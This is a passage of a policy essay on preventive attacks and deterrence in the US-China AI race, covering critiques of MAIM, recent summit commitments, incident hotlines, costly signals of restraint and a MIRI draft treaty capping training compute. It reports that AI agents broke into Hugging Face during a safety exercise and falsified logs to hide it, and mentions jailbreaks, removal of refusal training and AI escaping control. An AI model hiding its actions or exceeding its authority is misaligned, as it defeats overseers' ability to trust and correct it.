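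Arnold describes two possible mistakes. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, take this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss an important new design and do nothing until it was too late.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is making a real bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies notice 90% of real bids but also mistake ordinary work for a bid 10% of the time. Only about 32% of alarms would be correct. The worried state might attack anyway. If it puts the loss from a rival's success at 100 and the loss from attacking at 20, and the attack is sure to work, it does better by attacking whenever it thinks a bid is more than 20% likely.

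Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that MAIM would help by adding talks and inspections. They are right that governments would have to guess about each other's projects with or without MAIM. But MAIM also encourages governments to prepare for sabotage, which reduces what they would lose by carrying it out. If preparation cut the state's loss from attacking in the example from 20 to 4, the state would do better by attacking on its original 5% suspicion, before any alarm. The attack would probably be milder in that case, but there would be many more mistaken attacks.

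MAIM also depends on the speed of AI progress, and works best when that speed is moderate. Delaney thinks a rise to superintelligence over months or years would give China time to notice and respond. If the rise took much longer, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage, so China would have less reason to attack. If it took much less time, China might find out too late.

### Where the red line would be

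In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that governments have no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr later added that superintelligence will probably emerge through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. If so, there may be no single moment when a rival's project becomes intolerable.

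Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, which they call an intelligence recursion. This is AI research in which many AI systems design the next generation without people. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections this would take months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if necessary.

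It would be hard to tell from outside whether a developer had crossed this red line. A laboratory where AI does 95% of the research uses the same buildings, chips and electricity as one where AI does all of it. Delaney points out that a developer could also advance in steps so small that none seemed worth a war.

A second reply is that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. No rule states exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it were sure that NATO would not respond.

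These examples show that a state can be vague about its response, but they are less helpful when it cannot tell whether the forbidden act has taken place. Everyone would notice a national blackout, and radar can track an aircraft. AI research is harder to observe, so a government might punish a rival for crossing a line that the rival had not reached, and the rival would conclude that restraint brought no protection. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* makes the related point that MAIM as first proposed falls short of standard accounts of deterrence, in which one side communicates a clear red line and credibly threatens to impose a cost on anyone who crosses it.

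### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that sabotage lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective, because red lines are unclear, rivals can see little of each other's work, and a victim may not know who attacked it or be able to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that nuclear deterrence is the wrong test for MAIM. They argue that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states disrupt a project when it becomes threatening instead of waiting for an attack. Nor does it depend on attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it would never learn who was responsible.

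Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace lasted because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM bases stability on a standing threat of early attack. MAD also depended on vulnerability, but of cities rather than weapons. Under MAIM, the AI project itself has to stay vulnerable, so a nervous rival could sabotage it at any time.

Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call these efforts pre-emption, though most were preventive. The comparison has become less encouraging since they wrote in September 2025, because the strikes of June 2025 did not settle the matter and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026. Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the United States or China could if the other bombed its data centres. Such bombing would also be illegal under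 most readings of the UN Charter.

### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

Rehman and colleagues doubt that even a credible threat would deter a state from building superintelligence. The state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well try.

Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the leading state, and losing the project is worth 0, whether the state stops by choice or a rival wrecks it. Continuing is then worth 100 multiplied by the chance that sabotage fails, so, leaving aside the money it spends, the state should continue even if sabotage is 99% likely to succeed. If its rivals would reward restraint by holding back too, and the state values that outcome at 50, it should stop once sabotage is more than 50% likely to succeed. If sabotage also brought further losses of 50, perhaps through a wider conflict, that threshold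 would fall to about 33%.

Threats of sabotage therefore work much better as part of a bargain in which both sides slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow both sides, because if one state slows its rival, the rival will slow it in return. Delaney agrees that if China feared superintelligence enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own work. If China sabotaged American projects while continuing to race, it would be more likely to provoke the United States than to restrain it.

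Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that races regardless would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If it also refused to negotiate after several warnings, other governments would have much better evidence of its intentions and could consider stronger action. This might reduce the risk of attacking an innocent project, but the evidence would arrive only after the state's project had become harder to stop.

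Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage would probably slow AI progress but not halt it permanently. If each attack delayed a project by six months, a rival would need ten successful attacks to hold it back for five years. If each attack had a 90% chance of success, the chance of all ten succeeding would be about 35%. The rival could sometimes try again after a failure, but the developer would learn from every attack. A temporary delay could still be worth having, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to postpone dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

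Critics also disagree with MAIM's proponents about how well states should protect their AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that rivals gain little by attacking. Under MAIM, rivals could see the same protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. Companies will want better security anyway to keep out thieves and other criminals, and a rival could not easily tell which purpose it served.

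Mazarr doubts that the threat of large-scale sabotage is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that hitting so many targets is unnecessary, because the most advanced work depends on a few very large sites. This is probably true of a single training run. But a state that wanted to keep a whole country from building superintelligence would have many more targets, particularly if developers learned to spread their training over many smaller sites.

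Even a limited attack could escalate. Data centres support the economy and the armed forces as well as AI research, so the victim might see an attack on them as an attempt to weaken the whole country. The United States might also think China was bluffing, since many of China's past "final warnings" were not followed by action. However, Delaney expects most Americans to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance.

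Based on these considerations, Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. In that case, there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months. If they do, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM correctly describes what will happen.

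The same figures imply a chance of about 17% that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's judgements, and the attacks might be no worse than hacking. But in this estimate, sabotage leads to a confrontation about two-thirds as often as it restrains the United States.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Hendrycks and his co-authors consider sabotage attempts almost inevitable if a state openly bids for dominance. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) are much more doubtful that the race will end in war.

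| Variable | Pressure to attack is higher if leaders expect | Pressure is lower if leaders expect |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the balance of power | A large, sudden and lasting shift | A small or gradual shift, or a chance to catch up |
| Effectiveness of an attack | The attack to stop the rival's project | The rival to rebuild quickly |
| Cost of an attack | Little retaliation | A war between nuclear powers |
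| Future relations with the rival | War or extreme demands whatever they do | A tolerable peace |

The first and last variables correspond to the commitment problem in the preventive war model, since a state fears decline most when a stronger rival might exploit it. The middle two explain why a state might fear decline and still not attack. An attack on the United States or China would be expensive and might not work.

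Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a preventive attack is relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve an existing monopoly on AGI than when a state wants to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the revised version of the study, reaches the same conclusion. A state with a monopoly may be more likely to attack because it knows what it stands to lose and may have new ways to protect itself, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast.

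MAIM is designed mainly for the less likely of these cases, in which the trailing state attacks the leader. If the study is right, the greater danger comes later, when the leader attacks a rival that is about to catch up. MAIM would prevent that attack only if it stopped the monopoly from arising.

Burdette and Demelash find that an attack on a rival's AI project is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Import AI notes that this creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because teaching leaders how powerful AI could become may make them quicker to attack. MAIM makes the dilemma worse because it can deter only governments that take superintelligence seriously, and those governments have the strongest motive for a preventive attack.

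A RAND exercise gives some support to this concern. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants discussed an AI crisis with a simulated national security adviser. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. Real leaders might be more careful, because they would face the consequences of war. Theoretical work also supports the concern, however. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game, and finds that the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes racing and instability worse.

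*Superpowers and AGI*, published by the American think tank CNAS in August 2026, advises the US government to run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It does not say that the United States should attack, although press accounts describe the recommendation as a call to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres. The paper also recommends better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

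CNAS also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. Theft could restore the balance without destroying anything, and Delaney thinks a state that expects to catch up this way has less reason to attack. But theft would also leave two states with the technology instead of none, which would make things worse if the danger was that nobody could control it.

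### Whether the incentive disappears or moves earlier

If MAIM worked perfectly, no state would complete a decisive AI capability, so none could use one to disarm its rivals. The trailing state would no longer have to expect a sudden collapse in its power. But it would get this security by threatening to attack sooner, while the leader's project was still vulnerable. MAIM therefore moves the incentive to strike first to an earlier stage, when the capability is still being built.

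An attack at this stage would usually be less dangerous. Wrecking a data centre does not disarm a nuclear power, so the attacker would know that the victim could still retaliate. Arnold still fears a spiral like the one Schelling studied, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. This spiral should be weaker than Schelling's, because a state cannot protect its own data centres by destroying its rival's. The rival would still have its hackers and missiles, and would have a new reason to use them. To make itself safer by attacking first, a state would have to attack those forces as well, which would look much more like the disarming strike that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

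The timing is more worrying, because governments following MAIM would have to decide on sabotage in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps places the main danger in this period. Waiting for better evidence can make sabotage harder, because the leader's improving AI can help find and repair weaknesses in the leader's own networks. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could block sabotage altogether. A rival that expects to lose its chance has a reason to act earlier, on weaker evidence, and the leader has a reason to hide its progress or strengthen its defences before the rival acts.

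Governments could ease this pressure by agreeing to keep their projects open to inspection and vulnerable to attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly kept both superpowers vulnerable, but each could watch the other's radars and test flights from outside. A rival would find it much harder to see an AI company improving its computer security.

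## Reassurance between the United States and China

A government could try to reassure a rival by explaining dangerous incidents quickly or by promising not to use a decisive AI capability against it. Threatening sabotage instead gives the rival something new to fear. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI incidents, but they have no agreement on what either may do with a decisive lead. A promise not to use a decisive capability would be hard to believe, because it would be tested only after the country that made it had become too strong to punish.

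### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first commitment in Lima in November 2024. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House said they had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and that an official Chinese summary made the same point. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls this a nonbinding consensus and warns that it overshadows a harder problem, which is that AI that supplies information to commanders can give leaders false confidence in what they know. A president can therefore keep full control of the nuclear decision and still base it on a machine's mistake.

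In September 2026 Xi visited President Trump in Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but each government published its own account. The United States announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It gave no date for the channel to open. China said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and that AI must stay under human control.

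The Trump administration now says "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Despite its American name, the dialogue therefore concerns AI in general, including present systems, not only AI far better than humans.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Most of what the public knows about their agreement on AI comes from remarks by American officials afterwards. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and added that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a television interview (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said at one point that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that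 AI makes, and at another that no "major military operation" should begin without a person.

The wider rule would cover a drone choosing which truck to attack, while the narrower one might leave out a cyber operation that blinds a radar for half an hour. No written statement released after the talks contains either rule. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

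| Meeting | Commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts from both governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | Hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI | Written accounts from both governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | Set up a channel for AI incidents | Written American account |
| Washington, September 2026 | Keep AI under human control | Written Chinese account |
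| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Introduce "joint guardrails" | Trump, speaking to reporters |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Involve a person in major military operations | Bessent, in a television interview |

A deliberate first strike could comply with every commitment in the table if a person ordered it. The commitments are more relevant to an attack that no government ordered. Even then, the 2024 statement covers only the use of nuclear weapons, so it would not apply to an AI agent that broke into a nuclear command network on its own.

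### Why these steps are not arms control

Erica Lonergan argued in War on the Rocks (2026), before the Shenzhen meeting, that the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and notifications, that help rivals avoid misreading each other. Unlike arms control, the September agreements would not limit AI development in either country or change the balance between the two, and nobody would verify or enforce the agreements.

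Lonergan doubts that the two governments would accept arms control for AI at present. Neither could easily detect cheating by the other, neither would want to reveal its abilities, and neither knows how much military advantage it would be giving up. Chris McGuire, a former American official, said at a panel discussion that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, according to the US broadcaster VOA. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

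Confidence-building measures have helped rivals before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent the Soviets from misunderstanding its actions. In 2013 the American and Russian risk reduction centres also began to handle cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

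States can also abandon such measures easily. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the military information it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Lonergan sees some value even in such a failure, because a state that suddenly breaks a routine gives others an early warning. An AI incident channel could provide a similar warning only if the two governments used it regularly when there was no incident, so that each would notice if the other stopped.

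The channel resembles the 1971 agreement under which Washington and Moscow must report interference with their warning systems. But that agreement is binding and specifies which events a party has to report. The United States and China have not yet decided what counts as an AI incident.

### What an incident channel would have to do

A recent incident shows how such a channel might be used. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Suppose agents from an American company broke into a Chinese military network in the same way. China would see a very capable attacker from the United States breaking in and hiding its activity, as it would expect at the start of a disarming strike.

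Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise Washington might learn from Beijing about an intrusion. The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

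A call alone would do little to reassure China, because a guilty government would also deny responsibility. Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that an intrusion is the start of an American attack. If an innocent United States would always call to deny it, and a guilty one would call 80% of the time, the call lowers China's estimate only to about 17%. If the United States also sends technical records that an innocent government could always produce but a guilty one could fake only 20% of the time, the estimate falls to about 4%. In the example based on Schelling's model, in which a first strike was worth 95% as much as peace, this would be just low enough to keep China from attacking.

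The records would have to be ready within minutes, and they might reveal how the company's systems work. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Someone also has to answer the call. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Chinese officials refused to take American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officers do not want to communicate until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. A new telephone line would not change this. The two governments could help by agreeing in advance that technical staff may exchange certain facts, such as whether a particular AI agent is running on an American company's computers, without asking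 their leaders.

### Limits on attacks against nuclear command systems

The researchers Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, who take part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, have proposed more specific rules. Brookings published them in *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), shortly before the Washington summit. Sisson, who works at Brookings, wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

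Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes red lines that would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Jiang would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, and wants a military hotline for AI incidents. One government's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other government might take the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. The two countries would also need a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since each could otherwise use the term for a different degree of autonomy.

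These rules would add a good deal to the 2024 statement because they cover attacks on command systems as well as nuclear use, but they would still allow a person to order such an attack. A simpler rule would ban cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, whoever or whatever started them. It would end the argument over how much human involvement is enough, and a state that found malware in its command network would not need to prove that the software had acted alone. But it would require both armed forces to give up an option they may want in a war, and neither could easily check that the other had done so.

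Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China's Foreign Ministry already handles AI in its arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons. In the United States, several agencies share responsibility for AI.

The Chinese researcher Liu Chong argues for graded levels of risk rather than fixed red lines. A graded system could match a government's response to the seriousness of an incident. For example, technical staff might exchange messages if an AI agent scanned a military website, defence ministries might speak by phone if it entered a command network, and presidents might do so if it interrupted launch orders. This would suit AI better than a single line because AI systems' abilities and the harm they do can both grow in small steps. It would also give officials regular practice with minor cases.

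If intrusions are graded by severity instead of judged against a red line, a state could keep its own just below the level that triggers a serious response. The two sides might also disagree about an incident's level during the few minutes when it mattered. A fixed ban on interrupting launch orders, with graded responses to everything less serious, would avoid most of these problems.

### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

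Better communication can prevent an accidental war, but it does little to reassure a state that correctly believes its rival will soon be able to disarm it. Such a state wants to know what the rival will do with that power.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could answer that question convincingly. They define restraint as deciding not to threaten other countries' survival, even after acquiring AI that would make doing so easy. Restraint would benefit the United States by giving its rivals less reason to attack first. Patell and Guest do not think restraint is necessarily the best way to prevent a war, and they think it is unclear whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage.

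Restraint faces a commitment problem because a state promises it before having the power to break that promise. In one model, a promise backed by a penalty holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. Suppose a state would lose 10 in trade and reputation by breaking its promise. If it would gain 5 by attacking, it keeps its promise because attacking would leave it 5 worse off, but if it would gain 100, it attacks because it would end up 90 better off.

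Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. As AI improves, the gain from an attack might rise from 5 to 100 while the penalty stays at 10. The penalty might also shrink, because a state that dominates everyone else needs a good reputation less. Its record of good behaviour also becomes less informative, since it built that record when other countries could still resist.

The type-shift problem is that the people in charge, or their aims, can change. A rival may trust the present American government and still worry about a later one, or expect power to corrupt the leaders it now trusts. In the model, a rival holds back only if the chance of such a change is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it can tolerate a 20% chance. If each new president has a 10% chance of being willing to use the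 advantage, the chance that at least one is willing is 19% over the next two presidents and 27% over the next three. A promise not to use the advantage would therefore be credible for two presidencies but not for three.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

A state can make a promise more believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest use a classification of four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour affects how large it is.

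| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would embarrass its leaders if they broke it | The embarrassment may be small beside the gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI follow rules | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on that research | An aggressive state would pay too |
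| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the payment back by keeping the promise | A deposit with a third party | The deposit may be too small |

Sunk and installment costs can show that a state is willing to fight, but they fail to reassure a rival, because an aggressive state has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked early. Suppose an early attack would mean a loss of 20 for either kind of state, and a decisive advantage is worth another 100 to the aggressive one. The peaceful state would accept costs of up to 20 to prevent the attack, while the aggressive state would accept up to 120. The aggressive state would therefore accept any cost that the peaceful state would, so a rival cannot use these costs to tell them apart.

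A state that publicly pledges not to attack would face a penalty for breaking its word, but the penalty may be too small to deter it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained by it. Other countries usually enforce promises by refusing to cooperate later, which matters less to a state that no longer needs their cooperation. Patell and Guest still think there would be some penalty, because many leaders would rather govern a rich and admired country than rule the world by force.

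Deposits are more promising because they do not depend on anyone's disapproval. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States would not need the chips back, so the deposit could last indefinitely. However, a country with such powerful AI might take the chips by force, though it would then have to attack the rival and the host at the same time. Economic growth would also reduce the relative value of a fixed deposit. A deposit worth 10% of national income would be worth only 1% after the economy had grown tenfold. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

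### Making an attack impossible

A state could go further and remove its own ability to attack, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It could ensure that its AI systems either lack the abilities needed for dominance or refuse to use them even when their operators ask. If rivals were certain of this, they would not have to trust the state's leaders.

For now, developers cannot provide such a guarantee. Users regularly get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. Rivals would have to check every powerful system they knew about and confirm that there were no secret ones. A system might comply with its restrictions and still invent something that made an ordinary weapon decisive, or help build a successor without those restrictions. A system that passed its restrictions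 on to every later generation could solve this last problem, but it would make mistakes in them very hard to correct.

Weapons could carry restrictions too. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after its owner comes under attack. Its sensors would have to detect an attack, but the owner might fake one to unlock the weapon, and an enemy might hide one to keep it locked. A missile that disables itself when it enters a certain country's airspace needs only its own location, which is much easier to verify. But shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the arsenal, because a state with a hundred restricted missiles and a hundred ordinary ones could still attack with the ordinary ones.

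Patell and Guest also describe a system that would automatically disable some of a state's own AI, weapons or financial networks if the state launched a first strike. An enemy could set off the system by faking its trigger signal, so few governments would install it.

The measures available now are weaker. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more control over first strikes and covert operations. The wording of such a law would matter, because a first strike with AI-designed weapons might be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress about war would not have covered such a strike, since it applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted,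 or that the president expected to last, more than a week.

Some of these steps could also alarm a rival. If the United States announced strict rules for AI-designed superweapons, China might conclude that the United States was about to have some. Rules that covered all first strikes, whatever the technology, would carry less of this risk.

### How a rival's doubts make reassurance easier

In the examples so far, the rival expects the United States to gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think the task becomes much easier if the rival is unsure. It may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will obtain it, or that an American government would use it to destroy other states.

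Suppose China puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 0.5, the chance that the United States would then obtain it at 0.6, and the chance that the United States would then abuse it at 0.3. The threat China perceives is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 9%. If American reassurance halves the chance of abuse that China perceives, the threat halves too, to 4.5%, so reassurance can help without convincing China that the United States would never abuse its power.

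Whether this prevents a Chinese attack depends on how much the attack would harm China itself. Suppose domination would do China 100 units of harm, an attack would do it 5, and the attack was sure to work. China would then do better by attacking whenever it put the chance of domination above 5%, and reassurance would prevent an attack by bringing that chance below 5%. If an attack would do China 20 units of harm, which is more realistic for bombing data centres, China would hold back with or without reassurance. At the current level of doubt, reassurance is therefore most useful for preventing attacks that would do China little harm, such as covert sabotage.

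The calculation changes as AI improves. If the first two figures both rose to 0.9, the threat would be about 24%, enough to justify even the more expensive attack. Halving the last figure would cut the threat to about 12%, and China would hold back again. Reassurance would then matter more but be harder to provide, because the United States would visibly have more to gain by breaking its word. Work on measures that take years to set up would have to begin while the threat still looked small.

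A temporary promise can also be enough. If China expects to catch up within five years, it needs confidence only in what the United States will do until then.

American officials have not followed this advice consistently. In the interview about human control of military AI, Bessent also said the United States "must stay ahead". Trump's remark that the winner of the race "wins" suggests that the loser will be at the winner's mercy. Chinese leaders may treat such remarks as meant for American voters, but the remarks still tend to raise the estimates that a policy of restraint would try to lower.

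### The objection that states cannot trust such promises

Hendrycks and Khoja argue for MAIM partly on the grounds that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks that states could build trust deliberately. A state that cannot be sure of its rival may still become confident enough to prefer peace to a dangerous attack.

The reply works as long as the rival has real doubts or an attack would be very costly. It is much weaker if China is sure that the United States will soon have a decisive advantage and that Washington wants to use it. Patell and Guest accept that their measures would probably not fully reassure China in that case. The sceptics are right that a bare promise would achieve little. China already promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but American officials still worry about the growth of its arsenal.

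Mazarr also thinks promises alone cannot solve the problem, because the two countries trust each other too little. But Mazarr proposes that both formally promise not to attack the other's AI projects, as a basis for further steps. As part of a bargain, the United States could also promise not to use a decisive lead against China. The timing would favour the United States, because China would have to hold back now, while sabotage might still work, and the United States would have to keep that second promise only later, when China might no longer be able to respond. China would therefore have good reason to ask for something immediate in return, such as a deposit of chips or access for inspectors.

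### Surviving an attack instead of relying on a promise

Two strategies from RAND researchers try to reduce the need for trust. One, which Frelinger and Mueller call AGI Rideout, would have the United States make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many options open as possible for the period after AGI arrives. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower became less nervous once its nuclear forces could ride out an attack.

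Mazarr's version, Resilient Equilibrium, adds mutual restraint, better intelligence about Chinese AI and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. Its main element is resilience throughout society, including stronger computer security, protected infrastructure and plans for operating when systems fail. Mazarr expects gradual progress, so he sees a greater danger in a series of separate harms, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen. Resilience would help against these whether or not China was involved. If progress were sudden, however, a government might not have time to build the protection the strategy depends on.

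Resilience can also conflict with reassurance. Mazarr suggests protecting parts of the American AI industry by hiding and dispersing them. This would make it harder for a rival to check promises about the work done at those sites, and give it more reason to suspect a secret project. Stronger buildings, backup power and better computer security at sites the rival already knows about would protect the industry without adding to suspicion.

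To be reassured about what the United States will do with a finished system, China needs nuclear forces and command networks that can survive an AI-assisted attack. Protecting American data centres does not provide that reassurance. If China's forces and networks could survive, the United States would have much less to gain by breaking a promise of restraint. In the earlier example, its gain might fall from 100 to 5, and a penalty of 10 would be enough to make the promise hold. The United States would have to accept Chinese submarines that are harder to find and command networks that are harder to disrupt, even though these would also help China in a war that China had started.

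## A new treaty against superintelligence and how it would be checked

If nobody could build a decisive AI capability, a promise not to use one would matter less. The most detailed plan for a treaty to stop anyone from building one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), fifteen draft articles with commentary by researchers at MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a shorter account under the same title in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a closely related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its authors offer it as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law.

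The MIRI researchers mainly fear that a superintelligence would escape human control and kill everyone. They also mention the risk that AI could tempt states to strike first, and they expect a halt to reduce that danger too.

### What the draft forbids

Article I bans members from developing or deploying superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because a ban on an outcome is hard to enforce in time, the draft also limits computing power. It treats unauthorised training above those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove what the developer intended or predict what the model could do.

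The limits are on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | 10²³ operations | Banned |
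| Keeping AI chips together | Equivalent of 16 H100s | The chips must be in a declared, monitored site |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by then. The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

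A limit on computing power, like a count of chips, becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations and a decisive capability would take 10²⁷ today. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, that capability would fit under the limit in a little over six years. A single discovery can also save years of work. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

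Article VIII therefore restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The drafters cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produced it. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies had about 5,000 researchers in 2025, few enough for governments to track many of them. They admit that a few people trying a different approach to AI on ordinary computers might escape notice.

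### Who would run the treaty, and who might stay out

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and other countries could join later. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and update the limits. In an emergency, its director could tighten a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the Council would have to approve the change. That is much faster than changing the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, which takes 180 days.

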